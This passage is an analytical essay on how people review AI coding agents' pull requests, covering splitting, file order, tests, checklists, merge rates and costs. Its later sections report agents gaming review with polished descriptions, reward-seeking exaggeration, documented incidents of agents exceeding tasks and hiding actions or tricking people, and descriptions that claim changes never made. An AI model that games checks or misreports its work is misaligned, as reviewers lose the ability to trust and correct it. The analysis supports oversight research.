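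Tao and Kim got a more favorable result in 2015. According to di Biase and colleagues, students did better on review tasks after a tool had separated the changes, and took about as long. The study's design removed differences in ability but let students improve through practice. The two results may be compatible, because splitting a change could help people answer questions about it without helping them notice bugs that nobody asked about.

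There is better evidence that reviewers do worse as changes grow. In an experiment with 50 people, participants reviewed small changes significantly better than long, complex ones (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*). Participants with more working memory were also better at finding bugs that require comparing separate parts of the code.

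The mismatch between the API and the chat layer in the earlier product search is a bug of this kind. If the two parts are in different pull requests, even someone who reviews both has to remember the first while reading the second. Splitting may therefore make some bugs easier to find and others harder.

Records from real projects don't settle how small a change should be. The figures in GitHub's launch material for stacks favored shorter changes. But *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) counted files instead of lines in 330,343 pull requests and found a U-shaped pattern. More than 60% of files from pull requests of two or three files needed a bug fix soon afterward, compared with 35% from pull requests of ten files and over 59% from pull requests of more than 20. The paper suggests that very small changes may leave out context that reviewers need.

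Their measure of bugs is crude, though. It covers only files that the next pull request changed again, and counts a file as buggy if that later change was a bug fix. By this measure, 57% of the files were buggy. Some of those fixes must have dealt with older problems, and people often make very small changes to code that already has problems. The pattern is a reason to doubt that smaller changes are always safer, but it doesn't justify aiming for ten files.

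### The order of files

Most review tools list files alphabetically, so a file's name often determines how fresh the reviewer is when they reach it. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters by giving 106 people a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

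One bug was in the code for a shop's discounts. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received 10% off, but the code gave level 2 customers no discount. When the file with this bug came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.011).

The other bug added a default shipping surcharge to orders to the UK, on top of the UK surcharge. 52% of people found it when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Position may matter less for some kinds of bug, or the effect may be too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

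On average, participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters thought a file's position had not affected whether they found the bugs. Reviewers may therefore not notice their attention fading, even in a change of about 250 lines.

This supports small pull requests indirectly, because each one starts a new, short list of files. But someone who reviews four layers in one sitting may be just as tired by the end as someone who reads one long diff. In the records that Rahman and colleagues studied, each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that a given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a 15-file pull request has about 60% lower odds of getting a comment than one in a five-file pull request. The share of files that soon needed a bug fix rose only slightly with position, from 56.7% for the first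 file to 61.5% for the thirtieth.

Many reviewers already choose the order in which they read files. In *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), reviewers departed from alphabetical order about 45% of the time, often to begin with the largest diff, the tests, or the files the description focused on. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that code authors tell reviewers where the difficult part is. An agent could do this in one line of its description.

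### Reading the tests first

Tests are good evidence only if someone notices when they are wrong. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues had 92 developers review changes to JPacman, an arcade game, with errors planted in both the tests and the main code. The errors included bugs and problems that make code harder to maintain, such as misleading names. Reviewers saw the tests first, the main code first, or only the main code.

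| | Tests first | Main code first | Main code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in the main code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in the main code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in the tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability problems found in the tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

People who read the tests first found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, but far fewer maintainability problems in the main code. The other differences were not significant. Changing the order seems to have moved people's attention from the main code to the tests without increasing the total.

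The last column is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that tests will explain the code to a reviewer. People who never saw the tests found about as many bugs in the main code as people who did. (Running the tests would be another matter, since a failing test can reveal a bug that nobody noticed by reading.)

It may still make sense for reviewers of agents' work to start with the tests. If a team merges a change mainly because its tests pass, a bug in the tests can let many other bugs through, so it does more harm than a misleading name. Of 103 developers whom Spadini and colleagues surveyed, only 18 said they always or almost always start with the tests. Some considered tests less important, and others found them too badly written to learn from.

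### Checklists and guided reviews

A checklist gives reviewers specific things to look for. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of reviewers, who had an ordinary checklist, a guided checklist or no guidance. In the guided version, the review tool led people through the steps that applied to the change. The 67 participants each reviewed one small change and two large ones.

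| | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in the small change | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Bugs found in large change A | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Bugs found in large change B | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Average time for all three | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

Most participants had little experience of code review, and they found only about 8% of the planted bugs. Most found none, which makes it hard to tell which method works better. The guided checklist showed a significant benefit in the small change, and the ordinary checklist helped people find bugs faster in large change B. Neither benefit appeared in large change A, and with this many comparisons, a couple of significant results could be due to chance. The guided checklist had a clearer effect on time, as people who used it took about 60% longer.

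The ordinary checklist made one large change, B, feel less mentally demanding to review. But reviewers who reported a higher mental load found more bugs in some of the changes, perhaps because they were trying harder. So a structure that makes review feel easier may not make it more accurate.

*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that no review strategy is best in every case. It reports that checklists help with complex reviews but may make people worse at simple ones. The guided checklist did best on the simplest change, which fits the survey's general conclusion better than its finding about checklists.

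### Whether explanations help or lull

Reviewers can use a written rationale to decide what to check, but it can also lead them to believe that nothing needs checking. None of the experiments above tested for either effect. In the splitting experiment, for example, the pull requests had only a title.

Explanations from an AI system often fail to improve people's decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the system's answer. An explanation can be clear, and can even describe the system's reasoning accurately, without making a wrong answer easier to spot. Fok and Weld also think that most decisions don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

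*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) treats checking as an effort that people weigh against its benefits. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

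The same reasoning applies to a pull request. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check a change to a shop's free-delivery rule but has only five. If the agent writes a polished description calling the change correct and fully compatible, the check still takes 20 minutes, so the reviewer either skips it or relies on the description. The agent could instead write, more briefly, that a basket of exactly $40 before tax should qualify, and name the test that covers this case. The reviewer can check that in two minutes, and will find a gap if the test uses a $45 basket.

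Few pull requests are as simple as a maze, where an explanation can trace the path to the one right answer. A rationale can make one claim easy to check when the bug is somewhere else, and a reviewer who has confirmed that claim may be less inclined to keep looking. Descriptions can also be false, which the next section covers.

There is some evidence that context helps reviewers of human-written code. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review*, studies consistently find that extra documentation, such as diagrams of the program's structure, makes reviews more effective. This documentation shows how the parts fit together, which reviewers would otherwise have to work out themselves, but it isn't an argument that the change is correct.

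Evidence can make people confident without changing their judgment. In *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, students reviewed each other's programs with one of these three aids or with none. The aids made no significant difference to how well students judged whether a program was correct, and students were very confident in their judgments. They spent the least time without an aid, which the researchers interpret as a loss of engagement. Students may differ from professionals, but the result suggests that reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of a structure's value.

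Something similar may happen when professionals see that automated checks have passed. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) examined how reviewers discuss tests before and after a project starts using GitHub's service for running checks automatically. Reviewers talked less about defects and about improving the tests afterward, according to the main result as quoted in the replication record of FORRT's *When testing meets code review*. Perhaps a green check mark made them less careful, or perhaps the checks caught more problems before review began, which left less to discuss.

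### How far the findings carry over to agents

The experiments on splitting, ordering, test-first reading and checklists all used code written by people, sometimes by the researchers themselves, with bugs planted by hand. The findings about attention probably carry over to agents' code, because a reviewer's attention fades over a long list of files whoever wrote them. The findings about which bugs reviewers notice are less likely to carry over, because agents' tidy code lacks some of the clues found in careless human code. None of the experiments tested reviewers who had already reviewed dozens of changes that day.

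A few experiments have tested people on AI-generated work, including OpenAI's timed test of math solutions, the audits of research logs and the programming tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*. But these studies didn't compare a large agent-written change with the same change split into smaller pieces.

### What records of agents' pull requests show

Researchers have also studied thousands of agents' real pull requests. These records show what reviewers did, but usually not how many errors they missed.

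The size of a change is a good guide to how much discussion it will cause, at least within familiar projects. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,707 pull requests by agents and labeled the fifth with the most reviews and comments as high-effort. It then tested how well a model could identify these when they were opened. Given one high-effort pull request and one other, a model using only the number of changed lines ranked them correctly 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In repositories that were not in the model's training data, this fell to 65%. Adding other information, such as file types, raised the 65% to 83%.

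A size limit that works for one team may be wrong for another. More comments don't mean that reviewers found a larger share of the errors, because a 1,000-line change could get twice as many comments as a 100-line one and still receive far less scrutiny per line.

Studies of pull request descriptions have a similar limitation. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), Watanabe and colleagues found that coding agents differ consistently in how they write descriptions, and that these differences are associated with how much reviewers engage and whether they merge the change. But an agent that writes better descriptions may also write better code or get easier tasks. The same doubts apply to Dao and colleagues' finding that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request after criticism if its description contained a plan.

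*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also surveyed 239 practitioners about what makes an AI-written pull request worth reviewing. They wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code. The survey distinguishes reviewability from correctness, since a correct change can still be hard to review. Its results show what makes people willing to start a review, which matters when many changes are waiting, but not whether they then find the errors.

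Reviewers sometimes refer to code that the diff leaves out. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing code that the change didn't touch. About 6.5% of the comments named such code. In one, the reviewer told the agent to use a function already defined in a different file from the one it had edited.

The true share is probably higher, roughly 9% after adjusting for the automatic search's false matches and missed references. When Farrag checked the search against a labeled sample, about 82% of its matches on agents' pull requests were correct, but it found only about 59% of the real references. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, and the pattern was similar for human pull requests.

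These are only the cases in which the reviewer knew about the other code. A reviewer who doesn't know that a function exists can't point out that the agent should have used it, however small and well-ordered the diff is. A description that lists the related code the agent looked at might help, because a reviewer could then notice what is missing.

### Why merging is not evidence of correctness

Many studies of agents measure success by the share of pull requests that people merge. But a higher merge rate can mean either that reviewers have become better at recognizing good work or that they have become easier to persuade. Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests, of which 80 are correct and 20 defective, and a new style of description raises the merge rate from 70% to 80%. The team could now be merging all 80 correct pull requests, or 60 correct ones and all 20 defective ones.

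| | Correct changes merged | Defective changes merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old descriptions | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| New descriptions, if they make checking easier | 72 | 8 | 80% |
| New descriptions, if they only persuade | 64 | 16 | 80% |

A researcher can't tell the second row from the third using only the last column. They also need to know which changes were defective, either by planting the bugs themselves or by following the code long enough after merging for defects to appear.

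People merge some agents' pull requests with little or no review on GitHub. In the data that Dao and colleagues used, people merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests in under a minute. The share was 42.9% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. This gap probably reflects how people use the two tools more than the quality of the code. Some developers may read an agent's work before they open the pull request, so a fast merge doesn't prove that nobody checked it.

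Rejection is an equally poor sign that the code was wrong. In one hand-labeled set of rejected agent pull requests that Farrag describes, the most common causes were reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplication of other work, and failed builds or tests. Of these, only failed builds or tests are much evidence about the code itself.

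## What reviewability costs the agent and the team

Small changes, tests and written reasons may help reviewers find errors, but producing them takes extra work. An agent that must also make its work easy to check may solve fewer tasks and will probably use more computing power. People may wait longer for finished work. Agents and developers may also never try some good solutions because these don't divide into steps that a reviewer could approve one at a time.

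Nobody seems to have directly measured how reviewability affects a coding agent's work, by giving a capable agent the same tasks with and without a requirement to split its changes, explain them and stop for approval. Kumar and colleagues came closest with their spreadsheet experiment, in which approving plans added a little time and left the results much the same. The best evidence for coding agents comes from studies of narrower demands, such as writing tests or answering in a fixed format.

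### Writing tests

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, used 500 tasks based on real problem reports from open-source Python projects. They told two models to write at least one new test file per task, and told two others that usually wrote tests not to write any. They compared the results with those from runs under the ordinary instructions.

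| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in text written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −14.0% |

The last column counts output tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces and that AI companies charge for. None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 produced a fifth more output but gained nothing overall, since it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. The data for Kimi and DeepSeek are consistent with a loss of about six percentage points when these models skip tests, so they don't show that tests are useless. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction,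 so some of the differences may be due to luck.

Many of these tests would be of little use to a reviewer, because the agents wrote them mainly to see what the program was doing. On the tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 lines that displayed a value and only five that checked one. The study is therefore better evidence about whether tests help an agent work than about the cost of tests that a reviewer could rely on.

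Other instructions have a similar effect. Many projects keep a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md, that covers how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents followed these instructions well, and did more testing and exploring as a result. Costs rose by over 20% on average, but the share of tasks solved did not change significantly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness in three Python projects, although one way of supplying the file reduced unnecessary test runs.

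An extra 20% can be a small amount of money. In one of Gloaguen and colleagues' comparisons, the average cost of a task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from $1.30 to $1.51. If an engineer's time costs a dollar a minute, the extra 21 cents of computation is worth paying for if it saves a reviewer more than about 13 seconds of reading. Longer tasks will cost more, but they will also take longer to review.

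### Answering in a fixed format

Teams often want an agent's account of its work in a standard form, such as a template with a field for each kind of evidence. Filling it in while solving a problem might distract the model. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested this by asking ten models to answer questions in math, science and logic, either freely or in one of four formats. The six models that anyone can download lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points on average when the instructions asked for a format. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing, and the fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points.

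*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a more demanding form, closer to what a reviewer might want. The form was in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data so that programs can read it, and had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of explaining more from the effect of the format.

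| Model | Ordinary step-by-step answer | Same content as the form, in prose | Form in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On hard competition math, Sonnet was unaffected, while Haiku lost eight points from the fuller explanation and another 28 from the format. Even a strong model may score lower on problems near the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder math competition, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

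Results for Haiku 4.5 differ between the two studies. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it scored about one point higher with a format that had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Much of its loss in Fan's test came from running out of space before it finished, which is more likely with a long form. A short template may therefore barely lower a model's score, even when a long one lowers it a lot.

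Both studies found that models recover most of the loss if they solve the problem first and fill in the form afterward. In the version Lee and colleagues tested, this takes roughly twice as many tokens. Kim and Lee's translator similarly reduces the legibility tax in training by rewriting finished solutions. An agent usually writes its pull request description after finishing the code, so a template for the description probably does little harm to the code. A log the agent must fill in at every step could do more harm. These are only inferences, because none of the experiments involved long programming tasks.

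### Waiting for reviewers

Avery Pennarun, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, thinks that waiting takes much longer than the work itself. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026), he estimates that a bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes about five hours to get through a colleague's review. If a team of architects must first approve a design document, the fix takes about a week. An agent that writes the fix in three minutes saves only 27 minutes of the five hours. An agent can do a week's project in two hours, but somebody then has to split the result into pieces, each with its own five-hour review.

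Pennarun presents the factor of ten as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it, and gives no data. Waiting times on GitHub vary widely. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests took at most six minutes to merge, while merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of that gap must come from harder changes, which people are more likely to comment on.

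Studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests take longer to merge than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge several times faster, and that half of them receive no review comments. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found a slightly longer median time to merge for agents. It also points out that automated checks, release schedules or a reviewer's absence can cause delays, so time to merge is a poor measure of review effort.

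Splitting a feature into smaller changes can multiply the time a team waits for review. Suppose a 6,000-line feature becomes twelve 500-line changes, and each waits five hours. If reviewers must finish one before they can see the next, the team waits 60 hours instead of five. In a later post, *The software industry* (apenwarr, 2026), Pennarun blames this on GitHub's lack of support for stacks of dependent changes, but GitHub has since added that support. Several people can review the changes in a stack at the same time, so the wait could be close to five hours again, plus the time for any corrections.

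Stacks can't remove the waiting from staged approval, because the agent isn't allowed to continue until it gets an answer. If an agent has two hours of work and needs three approvals that take five hours each, the task takes 17 hours. The developer can do other things while waiting, but has to recall the task each time the agent asks for approval.

The best survey evidence on splitting comes from DORA, a Google research program that studies how teams deliver software. DORA's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* (2025) measured a team's batch size by the lines in its latest change, the number of changes in a release and the time needed for one task. In teams with smaller batches, AI use was associated with a larger improvement in product performance. It was also associated with less friction at work in those teams, but not in teams with large batches. However, the gain in people's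 own effectiveness associated with AI use was slightly smaller when batches were small.

DORA suggests that AI makes people feel effective by helping them produce a lot of code quickly, and that working in small batches reduces that feeling. If so, small batches benefit the team but leave the individual author feeling less effective. But these findings are associations between survey answers, and teams that work in small batches may be better organized in other ways.

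The benefit may also depend on releasing the pieces separately. DORA's *Working in small batches* warns against splitting work and then regrouping it before testing or release, because this delays feedback from users. A team that reviews four layers separately and releases them together may help its reviewers, but it doesn't find out any sooner whether the feature works for customers.

### Work that doesn't divide into steps

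Pennarun's main example in *The software industry* is a feature for Aperture, a newer Tailscale product that manages a company's use of language models. The feature lets a company limit how much each person or team spends. It needed three things that didn't exist yet:

- a way to write rules that apply to particular users (grants)
- an estimate of what each request to a model costs (pricing)
- a system that enforces the limits (quotas)

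Grants, pricing and quotas were useful only together, so Pennarun built them in a single change of about 12,000 lines. The first version of the quotas was bad. Fixing it meant reworking the underlying data structures, which changed how the program imported prices, which in turn changed how it stored quotas. Pennarun then split the finished code for reviewers into grants, then pricing, then quotas, and says developing the feature in that order would have been impossible.

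The example is good evidence that people don't always work out a design in the order that suits a reviewer. If the team had insisted on approving the grants before anyone started on pricing, reviewers would have approved a structure that soon had to change, and then had to approve the revised one. For this kind of work, staged approval can create a lot of extra work, as can a rule that agents must build a stack from the bottom up.

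But the finished feature could still have reached reviewers in several pieces. Limiting the size of what reviewers receive doesn't stop a developer or agent from exploring freely beforehand. Dividing the code afterward also takes less time than it used to. Jiang and colleagues' method splits an agent's patch in under five minutes, although the patches it has been tried on were far smaller.

The objection is still partly valid. Each of Pennarun's three parts was about 4,000 lines, four times the size that Google usually considers too large. Pennarun thinks that splitting them into twenty-four 500-line pieces would have been worse, and admits in a footnote that even the three-way split was an oversimplification. The data structures for quotas had to come before the grants that used them, "and so on in a big circle." Rootly had similar trouble when it asked agents for stacks, because reviewers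 couldn't judge the layers separately.

Pennarun also worries about changes that nobody attempts. He compares software to simulated annealing, a search method that starts with large jumps and gradually takes smaller steps. Small steps keep a mature product reliable, but they can leave it stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, even if a much better design exists further away. Training a model with MONA can similarly rule out good strategies.

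Agents make large jumps much faster to try. According to Pennarun, a 12,000-line experiment may now take no longer to write than a 500-line change used to. He expects about 90% of these experiments to fail, but the team can throw those away, and reviewers then need to see only the ones worth keeping. A size limit therefore hinders new ideas less, provided the team allows experiments that exceed it. Pennarun still wouldn't take such jumps in Tailscale's main product, which has millions of users. Nobody knows how much teams lose by not taking them, because teams don't keep records of the designs they didn't try.

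### Who pays in open-source projects

In a company, the same people write and review code, so time they save on one can offset extra time spent on the other. But in an open-source project, a stranger may save hours by using an agent while a volunteer does the extra reviewing. One person in Rahman and colleagues' survey objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour."

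In a survey covering both companies and open-source projects, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. About a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Rahman and colleagues use "reviewability debt" to mean the work reviewers take on when a pull request looks finished but its purpose, testing or ownership is unclear.

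Many reviewers refuse to take on that work. When asked what makes them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, 64.9% chose a vague AI-generated description, 51.0% chose a very large change that the author hadn't broken down, and 51.0% chose missing tests. Requiring clear descriptions, smaller changes and tests gives contributors more work, but some of it is explaining and testing their own changes, which reviewers would otherwise have to do.

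Part of the burden falls on honest newcomers. A third of respondents (33.1%) hold newcomers to a stricter standard than established contributors when they suspect that AI wrote most of a change, and 55.6% want the newcomer to show that they understand it before review begins. Some reviewers also described writing shorter, less educational comments. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Afroz and colleagues that estimated an 18% fall in the merge rate of one-time contributors. Ronacher describes a more drastic response in Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone it doesn't already trust.

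### One large change or a stack

To see how these costs can add up, suppose an agent saves a developer 240 minutes on a feature. The developer can submit the feature as one large change or spend 20 minutes checking that the agent has divided it sensibly into a stack of four pull requests. A reviewer needs five minutes to get started on each pull request. Suppose the reviewer then finds a fault in code that the rest of the feature depends on. The agent fixes it quickly, but the reviewer has to reread much of the feature if it was submitted as one large change, and only about one layer if it was submitted as a stack.

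| Minutes of people's time | One large change | Stack of four |
|---|---|---|
| Author checks the split | 0 | 20 |
| Reviewer gets started | 5 | 20 |
| Reviewer reads the code | 90 | 80 |
| **Total if the foundation is sound** | **95** | **120** |
| Reviewer rereads after a fix | 60 | 20 |
| **Total if the foundation needs fixing** | **155** | **140** |

The agent saves time in every case, since even the largest total is well below 240 minutes. The large change takes 25 minutes less than the stack when the foundation is sound, but 15 minutes more when it isn't. The stack therefore takes the team less time overall only if more than 62.5% of such features need their foundations fixed.

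The tradeoff is different for the reviewer, because the author spends the time splitting the work. The reviewer spends 100 minutes on the stack instead of 95 when the foundation is sound, and 120 instead of 155 when it isn't. The stack therefore saves the reviewer time overall if more than one feature in eight needs fixing. An open-source maintainer who insists on small changes and a contributor who resents them may both be right about what saves them time.

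The table leaves out the bugs that reviewers miss. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers asked for changes in about a quarter of pull requests. If the same share of features need their foundations fixed, the stack takes the team an average of 15 minutes more per feature. If a missed bug takes 300 minutes to deal with later, the team recovers that time if the stack helps reviewers catch one more bug in every 20 features. The experiments on splitting were far too small to detect or rule out a benefit of that size.

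With these numbers, a team should prefer one large change for routine work that rarely needs correcting, or for code whose parts make no sense separately. A stack is better if the foundation is uncertain, if a missed bug would do serious damage, or if reviewers have much less time to spare than authors. Reviewers also have to be able to review the layers at the same time. If each layer waits five hours for the one below, the stack takes 15 hours longer to get through review, which could matter more than any of the minutes in the table.

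## Can an agent satisfy the structure without doing good work?

A human colleague's pull request deserves a little more trust if it comes with tests and a clear description. These take effort and some understanding of the change, so careful developers supply them more often than careless ones. An agent can write them in seconds, whether the change is good or bad. If reviewers approve changes because they include tests and descriptions, agents may learn to produce these without the care they used to indicate. Meeting the letter of a requirement while missing its purpose is called gaming, whether or not the agent intends it.

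Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are defective. At first, 90% of the correct changes but only 30% of the defective ones have a convincing description. Later, the agent gets better at writing descriptions but no better at writing code, and the figures rise to 95% and 90%.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes with a convincing description | 810 | 855 |
| Defective changes with a convincing description | 30 | 90 |
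| Share of convincingly described changes that are defective | 3.6% | 9.5% |

Both cases have 100 defective changes, but a reviewer who approves every convincingly described change now merges 90 of them instead of 30. The chance that a convincingly described change is defective used to be 3.6%, compared with 10% for all changes, and now it is close to 10%.

Training can cause this if approval is part of the reward. Selection can cause it without any training, for example when a team tries four agents and keeps the one with the highest merge rate, or asks for five drafts and picks the best-looking one.

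The argument applies only to evidence that is about as easy to produce for bad work as for good. A description that calls a change correct is as easy to write when the change is wrong as when it is right. A Lean proof is much harder to produce for a false theorem than for a true one, so rewarding proofs does less harm, provided someone has checked the theorem's statement.

### Error, training and deception

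Suppose an agent's description mentions a test for a basket of exactly $40, but the change contains no such test. The remedy depends on why the description is false, and the reviewer can't tell that from the description alone.

| Cause | What happened | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent planned the test and lost track of whether it had written it | Comparing the description with the diff |
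| Side effect of training | Training rewarded descriptions that mention tests, whether or not the tests existed | Changing the reward |
| Deliberate deception | The agent had a record of skipping the test and claimed it anyway to get approval | Checks that the agent can't influence |

Training effects and deception can overlap. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might describe its work accurately to a careful reviewer but exaggerate to a hurried one.

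Agents sometimes deceive people. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). These incidents don't show how often agents deceive people, and most of the larger studies can't determine intent.

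### Descriptions that don't match the code

The largest study of false descriptions covers 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored each one from 0 to 1 on how well its description fitted the code. The score combines three simpler ones:

- **Scope:** is the description about as detailed as the amount of changed code would suggest?
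- **File types:** does the change include the kinds of files that the description mentions, such as tests?
- **Task type:** does the wording suit the kind of task, such as a bug fix?

The formula is score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type. File types have the largest weight because mismatches there are the most concrete. Gong and colleagues flagged any pull request that scored below 0.61.

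Suppose the free-delivery change scores 0.9 each for scope and task type. If its description claims a new test but the change has no test file, the file-type score might be 0, which would bring the overall score to 0.54 and get the pull request flagged. If the agent then adds a test file that checks nothing, the file-type score could rise to 1 and the overall score to 0.94. The score measures whether the description appears to match the change, not whether the code does what the description claims.

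This method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also hand-classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were at least partly wrong. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent never made. Another 22.0% understated the change, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text.

Two of the researchers checked the score against 600 pull requests they had labeled themselves. About 74% of the pull requests it flagged were serious mismatches, but it flagged only 55% of the serious mismatches in the sample. If these rates hold for the full dataset, about 300 of the 406 flagged pull requests are serious mismatches, and there are about 550 serious mismatches in total, or 2.4% of all the pull requests.

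The true number could be much higher. The 600 were spread across the range of scores, whereas 98% of all the pull requests scored above the threshold, so the sample provides relatively little evidence about the unflagged majority. If one in 50 of the 22,841 unflagged pull requests had a serious mismatch, that alone would add 457.

People merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from one agent, Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. People merged only 3.4% of those. Among the other four agents, people merged about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest. The overall gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that reviewers notice false descriptions.

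Many of the flagged pull requests may simply have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer can reject a pull request that contains no code without noticing that its description is false. However, the link between mismatches and rejection remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so descriptions may still matter somewhat.

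Mismatches that fooled reviewers are much harder to count. People merged 115 of the flagged pull requests, but some were probably false alarms, and in others the reviewer may have noticed the mismatch and accepted the code anyway. A false description that fools a reviewer probably also has the right length and names the right kinds of files, so the score would miss it and the records would show an ordinary merge. To count these, researchers would have to compare a random sample of merged changes with their descriptions by hand, or plant false descriptions and see how many reviewers notice.

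### Comparing descriptions with code automatically

A language model can read both the description and the code, so it should detect more than a formula based on length and file types. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six openly available models on about 52,000 changes from Apache's open-source projects. Each change came with a short message from its author, but in about 20,000 cases the researchers had used another model to make the message false, for example by naming the wrong file or describing a change that wasn't made.

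On average, the models caught about 64% of the false messages and wrongly flagged 14% of the accurate ones. (The paper's summary gives the averages the other way round, with 86% of false messages caught and 36% of accurate ones flagged. Its overall accuracy figures and its results for each kind of false message fit only the order given here.)

Because serious mismatches are rare, most of the warnings would be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 pull requests had one, the warnings would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 138 others at these rates. A reviewer who finds that eleven in twelve warnings are wrong may soon ignore them.

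In Gong and colleagues' study, the three most accurate models caught 84% to 96% of messages that claimed an extra change, the most common kind of mismatch, but only 50% to 67% of messages that gave a false purpose. In one example, a developer had removed a debugging line because it could cause a fault, but the false message said the purpose was to improve monitoring. None of the prompting methods the researchers tried exposed the error, because the real reason wasn't in the diff.

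The best result came from the model Kimi K2 when it was told to reason step by step. It caught 92% of all false messages and 82% of false purposes, but wrongly flagged 22% of accurate messages. Newer models may do better, but the changes in this test averaged only 36 lines, and an agent's pull request can be many times longer.

An agent could also respond to such a check by writing vaguer descriptions. If it writes only that it "improved the delivery code", the description contains little that the check could show to be false. A template with fields for specific claims would make this harder.

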